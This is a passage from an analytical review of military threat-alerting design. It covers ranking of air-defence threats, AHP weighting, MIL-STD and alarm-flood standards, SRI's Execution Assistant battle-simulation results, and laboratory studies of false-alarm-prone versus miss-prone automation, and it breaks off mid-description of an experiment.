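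The comparison shows that the software roughly imitates officers. It doesn't show that the officers were right, except that they and the algorithm both rated enemy aircraft higher than friendly ones. Imitation was partly the aim, since Liebhaber and Feher list several capabilities of a good system, including a priority list that closely matches the ones people make. Display designers later used such threat scores to decide which aircraft to dim on the screen.

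Officers who commented on the proposed display thought that ratings of "high", "medium" and "low" were enough. They didn't want a number because they thought it implied a precision that a judgment of threat does not have. They also asked for a history of how each rating had changed. The display lists every cue, with bars showing how far each one raises or lowers the rating, so that officers can see when a high rating depends on one doubtful reading.

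Most of the top six cues help to establish what an aircraft is. Range, speed and how close the aircraft will pass to the ship are among the 18 cues but not in the top six. Academic models of the same task have the opposite emphasis. Of the 56 earlier studies reviewed in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026), 49 used distance as a criterion, 48 used speed and only 17 used IFF status. The modellers may prefer distance and speed because radar supplies them as clean numbers. Officers who spend most of their watches looking at airliners have more reason to identify an aircraft before working out how soon it will arrive.

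### Comparing threats two at a time

Most officers can say whether a missile is worse than a drone and roughly by how much, though few people can say what share of their concern it deserves. The analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s, calculates weights from such comparisons. Experts compare two items at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose an officer rates a missile 3 times as important as an aircraft and 5 times as important as a drone, and an aircraft twice as important as a drone. These ratings fill a grid, with the reciprocal of each rating on the other side of the diagonal.

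| | Missile | Aircraft | Drone | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| **Aircraft** | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| **Drone** | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

The designer can closely approximate the weights by dividing each number by the total of its column, then averaging across each row. The missile column adds up to 1.53, the aircraft column to 4.5 and the drone column to 8, so the missile's weight is the average of 1/1.53, 3/4.5 and 5/8, or 0.65.

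The officer's answers don't quite fit together. If a missile is 3 times as important as an aircraft, and an aircraft twice as important as a drone, a missile should be 6 times as important as a drone, not 5. To measure the mismatch, the designer multiplies each row of the grid by the weights, adds up the results and divides by that row's own weight. With perfectly consistent answers about three items, every row would give exactly 3. Here the average, written λ, is 3.004. The consistency index is then:

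(λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1) = (3.004 − 3) / 2 = 0.002

where *n* is the number of items. Dividing by 0.58, the average index for grids of this size filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003. The customary limit is 0.1, so the officer passes easily. Had the officer called the drone twice as important as the missile while keeping the other two answers, the preferences would have run in a circle and the ratio would have been about 0.63.

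The check catches muddle but not error. An officer who got all three comparisons backwards would have exactly the same consistency ratio.

The scale causes a more serious problem if anyone uses the weights to set thresholds. In the earlier example of separate thresholds, missing a missile was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and missing a surveillance drone was 10 times as bad, a ratio of 100 to 1. No single answer on a scale that stops at 9 can express that ratio. With the weights above, the ratio is about 5 to 1. If missing a missile is still 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, missing a drone becomes about 190 times as bad, and the machine would report a possible drone at a probability of 0.5% instead of 9%. The weights are fine for putting events in order, but to set thresholds the designer has to ask experts directly how bad each miss is compared with a false alarm.

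The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Three items need 3 comparisons, but the Navy's 18 cues would need 153, and an expert would probably give the last ones little thought.

### Official scales

Military organisations already have several scales for deciding what comes first, and a designer may be tempted to adopt one. They measure different things.

Message precedence governs how fast a message travels. The Department of Commerce's *Government and Public Correspondence Telecommunications Precedence System* (1972) lists four levels, from highest to lowest: flash, immediate, priority and routine. Military messages use the same names. Flash covers first reports of contact with an enemy, with a usual delivery target of under 10 minutes. Immediate covers follow-up reports on that contact, with a target of 30 minutes, and the target for priority is three hours. The sender chooses a level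 by how soon the reader needs the message, regardless of the subject's importance, so a secret document may go as routine and an unclassified one as immediate. Ranking by urgency is a sound principle for alerts too, although even the flash target is far too slow for a missile a minute away.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, ranks hazards by combining how severe an accident would be with how likely it is. It remains the working standard in amended form, and a U.S. Air Force supplement of May 2026 refers to it throughout its rules on risk. The grid is as follows:

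| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic accident is one that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Under the standard, measured frequencies are preferable to verbal judgments where data exist, and "improbable" generally means less than one in a million.

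The grid suits decisions about which hazards engineers must fix before a system enters service, but it works badly for ranking live contacts. Nearly every armed attack could kill someone, so a mortar round and a salvo of anti-ship missiles both fall in the catastrophic column. The probability levels describe how often something will happen over the life of a piece of equipment, whereas the watchstander needs to know the chance that this contact is hostile now. The grid also leaves out the time left to act. Organisations can alter the grid with formal approval. According to the Air Force supplement, the test organisation AEDC treats both medium and low risks as low, so a "low" rating may mean different things in different organisations.

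MIL-STD-882E ranks remedies for hazards by effectiveness, and warning devices come fourth of five. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard, then change the design to reduce it, then add a device that interrupts the accident, and only after that rely on warning someone. Signs, procedures and training come last. The standard also grades software by how much depends on it. Software that displays information an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident falls in the second-highest of five control categories, even though a person takes the action. If the accident could be catastrophic, developers have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. Alerting software that could lead a crew to fire on an airliner would be a strong candidate for this analysis and testing.

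US military design standards for consoles and cockpits, chiefly MIL-STD-1472, use three levels of signal. A warning, normally red, means that a dangerous condition requires immediate action. A caution, normally yellow or amber, means that approaching danger requires attention but not necessarily immediate action. An advisory reports a normal state or a routine task. These levels come closest to what the air-defence console needs because they depend on how soon the operator must act. The designer must still decide which events require immediate action, and has to ask experts to do so.

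### Disagreement, old wars and time left to act

Experts disagree about threats more than ranked lists suggest. Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target as though all 20 had to be engaged at once. The rankings varied so much that the most common answers were not useful, so Taşdemir and Atan used the average and the median instead.

Averaging experts' judgments can produce a ranking that none of them holds. If one officer thinks a missile is 5 times as important as a drone and another thinks the drone is 5 times as important as the missile, the geometric mean, the standard way of combining pairwise judgments, makes them equal. Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one officer ranks the threats missile, aircraft, drone; another ranks them aircraft, drone, missile; and a third ranks them drone, missile, aircraft. Two of the three put the missile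 above the aircraft, two put the aircraft above the drone, and two put the drone above the missile, so the designer's final list will depend on the counting method.

Experts' judgments can also become outdated. The Navy participants of around 2000 had learned to tell airliners from military jets, and their cues reflect that work. A small one-way attack drone doesn't answer an IFF signal, may emit nothing that the ship can detect, and need not fly near an air lane. It may cruise at about 100 knots, while the Navy algorithm adds only 0.2 points for 250 knots. Slow aircraft were usually harmless when the officers formed their judgments, so a ranking built from those judgments would keep treating low speed as a sign of safety until someone changed it.

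The most common mistake in ranking threats is probably to rate only how bad an event would be. In this invented example, a watchstander must divide attention among three contacts, and losing the ship counts as 1,000 units.

| Contact | Chance of harm | Harm | Expected harm | Cost of looking one minute later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible missile, 40 seconds away | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Hostile patrol aircraft, 15 minutes from firing range | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | About 0 |
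| Drone that may report the ship's position within five minutes | 50% | 20 | 10 | About 2 |

Experts who rate severity alone would rank the possible missile and the patrol aircraft equally. Multiplying severity by likelihood puts the patrol aircraft well ahead. But the watchstander loses nothing by waiting a minute to look at the patrol aircraft, whereas a missile would have hit by then. Ranking by the harm from delay puts the possible missile first and the patrol aircraft last, assuming the crew has a defence that works within 40 seconds. Interviewers should therefore ask experts what the crew would do with an extra minute. Taşdemir and Atan found that only 5 of the 56 studies used the target's time to arrival, which suggests that modellers seldom ask this question.

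Analysts who defend computer networks have run into the same problem. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 87 core studies of software that screens security alerts. They report that overloaded analysts skim by severity score and suppress whole classes of alert, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit. Several of the studies they cite found severity alone inadequate for setting priorities. The usual remedy is to also consider the importance of the machine under attack, its recent history and intelligence about known attackers. This requires a decent inventory of the organisation's machines, which many organisations lack.

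### Keeping the top level rare

Every expert has a reason to rank events too high. Nobody faces an inquiry for overrating a harmless contact, and each specialist knows the threats in their own field best. This causes harm only when the experts' lists are combined. For example, under the 1972 rules, operators handle flash messages before all others, in the order they arrive. If every sender marked every message flash, operators would handle all messages in order of arrival, however urgent they were.

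The MIL-STD-882E grid would encourage this if a designer used it for attacks. Of the five boxes in the catastrophic column, three are rated high, one serious, one medium and none low.

Most alarm engineers in civilian chemical plants and refineries follow the ISA-18.2 standard and the handbook EEMUA 191. As a rule of thumb, this guidance recommends that about 5% of alarms be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Under the same guidance, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, two is roughly the most that is manageable, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood.

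On the ship with 2,000 contacts, the midpoint threshold produces 319 alerts in a four-hour watch, or about 13 every ten minutes, which would count as a continuous flood in a refinery. The strict threshold produces about 20, or just under one every ten minutes, which is within the guidance but misses more threats. The graded alarm marks only 6% of its alerts red, which looks healthy, but it produces as many alerts in total as the midpoint threshold. A designer could easily satisfy the percentages by adding trivial low-priority alarms, so the limit on the total is needed as well. To meet that limit, the graded alarm would have to replace most of its amber alerts with silent changes to the list.

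These limits come from plants that are not under attack. A warship may face twelve missiles in a minute, and a quota that demoted seven of them would make no sense. The shares make more sense for ordinary watches, where a crowded top level almost certainly means poor ranking. Raids are better handled by a separate plan that groups related contacts and orders them by time to impact. A quota is still useful during design. If the experts may put only five of a hundred events at the top level, anyone who wants to add a sixth has to say which one to move down.

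### Learning the ranking from data

Instead of asking experts which cues matter, a designer can train software on past cases to identify them. Taşdemir and Atan note that in air defence, secrecy and small samples make it very hard to collect enough records of real engagements and their outcomes. Network defenders have far more data, since large organisations handle alerts all day, and their results are the best available indication of how well trained software can rank threats.

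One system that Ndichu and colleagues describe caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts in an organisation's security centre while wrongly flagging about 1 harmless alert in 100,000. Another, DeepCASE, cut analysts' workload by about 90% by grouping similar sequences of events so that an analyst could judge a whole group at once. Both results come from real company data. Several of the people who wrote the survey also helped to build the first system, but they left the grading of its evidence to a colleague with no stake in it.

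Evidence of that quality is uncommon. A 2025 system that used analysts' feedback to learn how to prioritise alerts passed 37% fewer cases back to them, but the feedback was simulated. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the research took place in working security centres, and that few studies of deployed systems report defences against attacks made to look harmless. Tests can also mislead if researchers mix old and new cases at random, because the software then trains on examples that came after the events it has to judge. Labels are scarce even in this field. In one large organisation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Much of the training data consists of analysts' past decisions, so the software also learns their mistakes.

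The air-defence model that Taşdemir and Atan published in January 2026 shows how much a lack of outcome data can undermine a learned ranking. They collected 223 target cases from published studies, each with a threat score, and described every case by 26 criteria. Only 1,552 of the 5,798 values were available, so they estimated the other 73% from similar cases. They then trained a small neural network to predict the threat score. On the cases held back for testing, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the threat scores.

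That figure means less than it seems to. The published scores came from other researchers' formulas, not from attacks. Taşdemir and Atan combined each score with their own weighted sum of the same 26 criteria that the network receives as input. The network could therefore do well largely by learning to reproduce that sum. They also filled gaps in the data using cases with similar threat scores, which leaks information about the answer into the inputs. They set each criterion's weight to its share of all the uses they counted in earlier studies, so distance counts about ten times as much as time to arrival because ten times as many papers had used it.

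In a trial with five targets, the model ranked a bomber first, with a score of 0.73, and an aircraft designed to attack air defences last, with 0.59. Taşdemir and Atan explain that the second aircraft scored lower partly because its weapons have a longer range, which many crews would take as a reason to worry sooner. They suggest that the model's scores could set priorities for automatic engagement, but the evidence doesn't support that use. They acknowledge that they have not tested the model on noisy data in real time and that a neural network's reasoning is hard to inspect.

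The model counts missing information as a risk in itself, so a contact that the sensors can barely detect moves up the list instead of dropping off it. This feature is worth copying, but crews would have to watch for an enemy who exploited it with faint decoys.

Experts should still set the threat levels for rare and lethal events. They can reason about an attack that has never happened and explain their ranking. Someone must also be accountable for the ranking. MIL-STD-882E requires a named authority to formally accept each risk, and a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. A trained network can't be accountable for its rankings, but its developers and the commander who approves it can.

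The case for learned ranking is stronger for lower-priority contacts, which are plentiful, because mistakes there do less harm and crews find out within minutes whether a contact was a fishing boat. Software can weigh all 18 cues for every contact, while tired officers stop at the first six. It can also detect that a cue is no longer informative years before anyone repeats the interviews. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training the software on earlier cases and testing it on later ones, counting only as many top-ranked alerts as the staff can check, and comparing the result with a ranking by severity alone. The same test would suit a ship, and a navy could add the officers' own list to the comparison to see how well it performs on a month of recorded watches.

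## Alerts graded by experts in a simulated Army operation

A ranked list shows which threats matter most, but a working system also has to decide from second to second whether the latest report justifies an interruption. The most fully documented design for this is the Execution Assistant, which Wilkins and colleagues built at the research institute SRI International with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They first published the design in March 2003, and the version dated 2011 is a later copy. It is still worth studying because the paper gives the rules, the default settings and the number of alerts produced.

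The team had in mind an Army battalion of 400 to 600 soldiers and vehicles, spread over a wide area. GPS devices would report friendly positions, sensors would report suspected enemies, and a network would share both. Battalion, company and platoon commanders would each have a copy of the assistant, so they could do other work and look at the map only when it alerted them.

The assistant filters reports by comparing them with the battalion's plan. Suppose a squad of ten is due at a hilltop at 0700. If its job is to observe a valley, one soldier on the hilltop may be enough, but an attack may need all ten. The squad's position is also hard to define. When soldiers are strung out around a bend in the road, their average position may be a spot where nobody is standing. The team therefore listed 62 types of mission, drawing on Army field manuals and military experts, and wrote separate monitoring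 rules for 37 of them.

### Information worth having and alerts worth giving

Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information, which is how much a fact would help someone make a decision, from the value of an alert, which also accounts for how disruptive the alert would be.

The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A commander would normally want to know that a supply truck is late, but not while the lead platoon is under fire. Conversely, a bridge collapse that morning is not news to a commander who already knows about it, but an alert becomes valuable in the afternoon if the commander is about to send a company across and seems to have forgotten.

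Horvitz and colleagues had assigned numbers to both the benefit of an alert and the disruption from the interruption. The SRI team kept the idea of weighing the two but did not use numbers. Their rules either drop a possible alert or give it one of four priority levels, which are named after those for military messages. The highest is flash.

They had several reasons. Nobody could list every outcome of a battle and put a value on each, and only the commander knows some of what matters, such as how the international press will report the operation. An alert is also a discrete event that can be presented in only a few ways. They compare this to a driver reading a fuel gauge, who can ignore the exact level once he knows whether he needs to stop before the destination. Finally, they feared that precise calculations from a crude model would give people false confidence.

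These are good reasons not to show a commander a numerical score such as 0.73, but weaker reasons to leave the costs unstated, since any alarm rule implies them. Without a common unit, it is also hard to check whether the rules for enemy contact and late arrivals make the same trade-off. The alert levels mostly reflect severity. Flash alerts generally concern threats to life, and the lower levels concern threats to the plan, so a distant danger to life could outrank a problem with the plan that needs an immediate response.

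### Rules for limiting repetition

To avoid issuing an alert every time an enemy vehicle moves, the assistant keeps a "threat envelope" for each friendly unit, a running list of the hostile tracks close enough to endanger it. The assistant alerts the commander at the first contact, and after that only if the enemy force in the envelope becomes significantly stronger or its nearest member comes significantly closer.

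Friendly fire needed a different rule, because units on the same side are often within range of each other's weapons. Army plans give each unit an area with boundaries. While two units stay inside their own boundaries, the assistant gives no alert, however close together they are. If one unit strays into the other's area and comes within weapons range, the assistant gives a fratricide alert. It also checks requests for fire. If friendly troops are near the target, the person making the request has to confirm it, and the troops at risk then get an immediate warning. The team acknowledges that the boundary rule does not detect a unit that is inside its own area but facing the wrong way.

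Other rules depend on timers and thresholds, and users can change the settings. By default:

- After an alert about an enemy, the assistant holds back further alerts of the same type about the same object for 90 seconds. For alerts about friendly units, the interval is 120 seconds.
- After 12 minutes an alert "expires" and can no longer hold back a new one, because the user may have forgotten it.
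- A unit is out of position when it is 150 metres from where it should be, and late when it is 30 seconds behind schedule. A closely coordinated mission might reduce the 30 seconds to 10.
- If a unit drifts further off course or falls further behind, the assistant repeats the alert only when the deviation passes a further threshold, and usually at a lower priority.
- When several subordinate units cause related alerts, the assistant can merge them into one alert about the parent unit.

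The timers assume that users notice and remember what the assistant has recently told them. The assistant models the user's state of mind only from the record of past alerts and general conditions such as the pace of operations. A commander who misses a fratricide alert in the noise of a firefight will not get another about the same unit for two minutes. The ninety-second interval is also long enough for an enemy vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour to cover 500 metres. The paper gives no experimental basis for any of these intervals.

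The right delay also depends on who receives the alert. SRI adapted the assistant for teams of robots in about one person-week. A robot that loses sight of its target needs the alert immediately so that it can start searching. A person supervising the robot gets an alert only if the robot fails to find the target again within a set time, so the supervisor isn't interrupted when the robot recovers on its own.

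### Ninety minutes of simulated battle

The SRI team tested the Army version with a detailed military simulator. The main scenario lasted 13.5 hours, but the first 12 followed a script with a few dozen tracks and reports. In the last 90 minutes, the simulator produced more than 45,000 events, or about eight a second. A filter removed reports that were irrelevant to the plan or contained no significant change, and passed on 13,000. The assistant produced alerts within two seconds of receiving a new fact, compared with the five seconds users had asked for.

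| Level of command | Soldiers and vehicles | Alerts | Flash alerts | Average time between alerts in the last 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 400–600 | 78 | 26 | 74 seconds |
| Company | About 100 | 36 | 14 | 2.5 minutes |
| Platoon | About 30 | 7 | 2 | 13 minutes |

All but five of the battalion's alerts came in the last 90 minutes. Of the 78, 33 concerned enemies near friendly units, 17 concerned enemy movement along likely approach routes and 9 concerned fratricide risks. (The categories in the paper add up to 74, and it does not explain the other four.)

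Alerts could bunch together. In one excerpt from the log, the battalion's assistant gave four within about a minute. At 08:04, it reported enemy activity at a point where the plan called for a decision on whether to attack. The other three alerts were a report of eight vehicles on a likely enemy approach route, a flash warning that a platoon from A Company had strayed close to one from B Company, and a report that the enemy was now 450 metres from the reconnaissance platoon.

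A Company's assistant gave only the fratricide warning in those two minutes. At 07:58 it had reported that the same platoon was a kilometre off its route. The assistants all work from a shared picture, so the battalion, the company and the platoons involved can all get a fratricide warning without waiting for someone to pass it on. The design does not specify which of them should act on it.

The battalion's rate comes to about eight alerts every ten minutes, four times the most that the refinery guidance considers manageable for one operator. The company's rate of four would also be too many, and only the platoon's rate is comfortable. The guidance was written for refineries, though, and a battalion headquarters has more than one person to deal with alerts. Still, the battalion's alert rate was high even after the rules cut 45,000 events to 73 alerts.

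A third of the battalion's alerts had the highest priority, "flash", compared with the 5% that the refinery guidance recommends. This makes it less useful to show only flash alerts when the pace picks up, which is one of the assistant's remedies for overload. At least 21 of the 26 flash alerts came in the last 90 minutes, so a commander who had hidden all other alerts would still have received one about every four minutes. Flash alerts this frequent may be unavoidable in heavy fighting, but the label then does little to show which of several deadly threats to deal with first.

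### The experts' verdict

The SRI team and its military experts reviewed the alerts from this scenario and judged that less than 10% were not valuable enough to give. None of these were flash alerts. The reviewers also concluded that the assistant had reported every important situation. Wilkins and colleagues say they deliberately favored avoiding misses, and that cutting more alerts would have risked losing a valuable one.

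This is useful evidence that experienced people found the alerts sensible, but much weaker evidence that the assistant would help a commander, because nobody measured a commander's performance. Several people ran copies of the assistant on separate machines during the test, but the paper does not report whether anyone noticed the alerts sooner, made better decisions or lost track of other work. SRI built the display to help with evaluation, not for soldiers to use.

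The graders were also close to the project. The paper credits two experts, from the defence contractor SAIC and the Institute for Defense Analyses, as its "primary collaborators and evaluators", and the team had developed its rules with domain experts. People who help decide what deserves an alert will probably approve of the alerts that result. The paper includes the caveat that other experts might have different preferences, but it does not report how often the graders disagreed. It also does not describe a list of important events drawn up before the run, which would have been a stricter check for missed events.

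None of the 26 flash alerts was judged unwanted, but the sample is small. If one flash alert in ten were unwanted on average, and the alerts were independent, a sample of 26 would still contain no unwanted alerts about 6% of the time. One straying platoon could cause several alerts, so they were not independent, and the uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests.

The test also gives little evidence of how often alerts would occur in quiet periods, when real threats are rare. It produced just five alerts in 12 hours, but those hours contained only a few dozen scripted tracks and reports. A realistic night with wandering civilians, stray animals and faulty sensors might have produced many more alerts.

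The team had no data on how many unwanted alerts would make users perform worse or switch the assistant off. They cite a children's intensive care unit where 86% of alarms were false, and say soldiers would never accept that rate. This leaves a wide range between that rate and the 10% they achieved.

### What later systems changed

The SRI assistant left the commander to decide how to respond to an alert. *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2008) applied the same monitoring framework to US Air Force transport flights and added software that works out new schedules when something goes wrong. Flight managers tended to fix each problem in isolation, and the fix for one flight could disrupt others. Showing the effects on other flights with the alert can save the user some of the work that an interruption creates.

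*Adaptive Plan Monitoring Systems for Military Decision Support* (Allen and McCormick, Lockheed Martin, 2005) describes two plan monitors. One let Army commanders choose what to monitor and change the criteria during an operation. The other, for air campaigns, graded how serious a deviation was, so that an aircraft a few metres outside its corridor would not count as a severe problem. When planners added a new type of activity, the software applied the grading rules of the nearest broader type so that monitoring could continue. Those rules may fit the new activity badly, and the paper reports no test results.

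Wilkins and colleagues thought machine learning could replace some of their handwritten rules but did not try it. Network security researchers have since tried this on a large scale. Thirty of the studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed deal with combining related alerts into a single account of an attack, a more ambitious version of SRI's merging rule. Most of the representative ones, however, used only public test data or simulations.

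The US Army Research Laboratory instead asked people who use reports to rate the reports' value. For *Knowledge Elicitation to Prototype the Value of Information* (2012), Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues had three intelligence analysts fill in grids. The analysts first rated combinations of a source's reliability and a report's plausibility from 1 to 9, then combined that rating with the report's age and the pace of the operation to get a value from 0 to 10. The laboratory built software around these ratings. Because averaging three people's answers hides their disagreements, Hanratty and Hammell began revising the model to represent differences of opinion as well in *Utilizing Type-2 Fuzzy Sets as an Alternative Approach for Valuing Military Information* (2019).

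A larger study found that soldiers valued a warning much less when its source was unreliable. In *Discerning the Role Context Plays in the Value of Information* (2019), Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues asked 77 soldiers to rate the value of short reports in an imagined operation in Iraq. Each soldier saw reports from a source with one of four levels of reliability. A warning of a roadside bomb scored 9.3 on average when the source was usually reliable, 8.0 when its reliability was unknown, and 5.8 when it was known to be unreliable. The group with the unreliable source gave 4.8 to a report of fighting outside their area, and the difference between their two scores was not statistically significant. Yet every soldier in that group recognised that the bomb warning met one of the commander's priority needs for information.

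One of the laboratory's military experts compared this result to crying wolf. If soldiers treat alerting software in the same way, labeling a warning "flash" will not make them take it seriously once the software has a reputation for being wrong. The comparison is limited because the soldiers read a description of the source and had not experienced its false alarms. They also rated reports at leisure, whereas operators receive alerts while doing other work.

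For the unanswered question of how many interruptions users will tolerate, recent work on AI assistants offers a method. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents that ask their users questions, and scores each session as:

utility = reward − λ × attention cost

λ is how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. It differs from person to person, so the paper reports reward and attention cost separately and calculates the value of λ at which two ways of working are equally good. Suppose a sensitive alarm setting brings 10 more units of reward than a quiet one but uses 5 more units of attention. The two are equally good when λ is 2, and anyone with a higher λ would be better off with the quiet setting. A navy or army could compare alarm settings this way without first agreeing on a value for λ, although it would still need to measure the reward.

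The biggest gap in the SRI design was that it didn't measure how busy the user was. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) tested a wearable Honeywell system that estimated a soldier's workload from brain and heart sensors. When workload was high, the system played a louder tone before high-priority radio messages and sent low-priority ones to a handheld screen as text. To avoid confusing the soldier by switching back and forth, it stayed in this mode until workload had fallen and the soldier had read the waiting messages and pressed a button.

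Eight volunteers, none with military experience, walked a route outdoors while playing a platoon leader. In the busy condition, they received almost nine messages a minute. With the system, they kept more accurate counts of the soldiers and civilians reported to them and sent the right squad forward more often. They also responded to an urgent task in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, but this difference was not statistically significant.

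However, volunteers using the system left the low-priority messages unread, so they answered none of the questions about them correctly. Without the system, they answered 30% correctly. These figures are rough because only five volunteers' answers survived a data-logging problem, but they suggest that in any scheme that demotes alerts, a busy person may never read the demoted ones and could miss a real threat that the software has wrongly demoted.

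Few crews would want to wear a brain sensor for a whole watch. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, propose estimating workload from data that a submarine already records. Their design is for a watchstander who handles weapons and also monitors cybersecurity alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. The software would rate the workload as high if, for example, the submarine was tracking more than 15 contacts, had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour or had detected a torpedo in the water. It would then raise the threshold for showing low-value alerts. It would also estimate the risk of a cyberattack from outside connections and, when that risk was high, be more likely to show alerts even if the watchstander was busy.

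An attacker could exploit a system that shows operators fewer alerts when their workload is high. Partly for this reason, Conklin and colleagues leave the volume of non-cyber alerts out of the workload estimate, although elsewhere they list alert volume among its inputs. They also worry that watchstanders would come to trust the filter too much, so their design records every alert that the software handles alone and regularly makes the watchstander review a sample. The design has not yet been tested with a crew, and its central idea, that a submarine's own data can predict when its operators will start making mistakes, is still a hypothesis.

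## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and missed alerts

A sensitive alarm catches more threats, but it helps only if people keep responding to it. In the ship example, the midpoint threshold beats the strict one only if the crew acts on at least about 40% of its alerts. Psychologists study how people respond by giving them an imperfect alerting aid and other work to do at the same time. In the usual design, two groups have aids that are right equally often, but one aid errs mostly by giving false alarms and the other mostly by missing targets. The experimenters then compare how well the groups handle the targets and their other work.

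### A gunner who also operates a robot

*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) tested aided target recognition for a tank gunner. The US Army was then planning a vehicle with a crew of three and nobody assigned to operate its ground robot. In an earlier workload model, the gunner had the most spare time of the crew, but the simulated gunner sometimes stopped looking for targets in order to attend to the robot.

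Chen and Terrence recruited 24 university students and gave each three jobs at once. As gunners, the students turned a simulated sight through 360 degrees, fired on hostile targets and reported any civilians they saw. As robot operators, they searched a different area for enemy soldiers. Every 33 seconds they also answered a question from a synthetic voice, such as which direction the enemy was from the robot.

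The AiTR software cued the gunner to the direction of a hostile target with a vibration at the waist and a mark on the screen. Each 15-minute drive had 10 hostile targets and 10 occasions when no target was present. Twelve students used a version that cued all 10 targets but also gave 8 false alarms, so 10 of its 18 alerts were real. The other twelve used a version that gave no false alarms but missed 8 of the 10 targets. Both versions were correct on 12 of the 20 occasions, or 60%.

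Each student did three drives, each with a different robot task. The table shows the share of hostile targets the students detected while acting as gunners.

| Robot task | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the robot's video | 78% | 61% |
| Watch the video, check still images and send reports | 55% | 53% |
| Drive the robot with a joystick and send reports | 64% | 50% |

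The false-alarm-prone version has the higher figure in every row, but Chen and Terrence report no statistically significant overall difference between the two versions. Neither group simply followed its cues. Students with the false-alarm-prone version found only about two-thirds of the targets, although every target was cued. In an earlier experiment, students with perfect cues had found more than 80%. Students with the miss-prone version had cues for two targets but found between five and six, so they must have been searching for themselves.

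The better type of cue also depended on the student, which the averages don't show. Before the drives, the students filled in a 21-item questionnaire about how well they concentrate and switch between tasks, which psychologists call perceived attentional control. Students with low scores found more hostile targets with the false-alarm-prone cues, and students with high scores found more with the miss-prone cues. Chen and Terrence think that low scorers followed the software closely, which worked well when it flagged every target and badly when it missed most of them. High scorers seem to have ignored many of the false-alarm-prone version's alerts, but they searched effectively when the other version was silent. The same pattern appeared in the robot task. The two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the software.

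This reversal might explain why earlier experiments disagreed about which error is worse, but it rests on only 24 students, or about six per group when divided by type of cue and questionnaire score. The reversal is statistically significant for hostile targets (p of about 0.015) and barely significant for the robot task (about 0.04). Chen and Terrence report a similar effect for civilians as significant, but their test statistic gives a p of about 0.08. An army would need a much larger study before it used questionnaire scores to choose gunners or set their alarms.

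### Slower responses and divided attention

Joachim Meyer proposed that the two kinds of error act separately, with false alarms lowering only compliance and misses lowering only reliance. He later measured these effects in work with Wiczorek.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this idea by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots. The pilots flew a simulated drone and searched the ground for small, camouflaged targets while monitoring gauges that showed a system failure ten times. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect auditory alarm. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

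| | No aid | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, light workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, light workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, heavy workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, heavy workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Eye tracking showed that busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, compared with 4 to 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect or miss-prone alarm. They then spent about seven more seconds checking that the failure was real. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked promptly when it sounded, but in quiet periods they spent 19% of their time watching the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no alarm. They found 61% of the ground targets, compared with 89% for pilots with no alarm, although that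 difference could be due to chance.

Three false alarms were enough to produce these delays when pilots were busy. With a light workload, the same pilots were less than a second slower than pilots with a perfect alarm. The percentages for heavy workload come from about ten pilots in each group and only a few failures per pilot, so the exact figures are uncertain.

These results fit Meyer's proposal, with one exception. The false-alarm-prone alarm rarely missed a failure, yet pilots who had it looked at the gauges about as often as pilots with no alarm. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007) followed this up with an experiment that gave participants many more errors to learn from. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that they could read only by doing mental arithmetic.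 A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. Another group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both alarms were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

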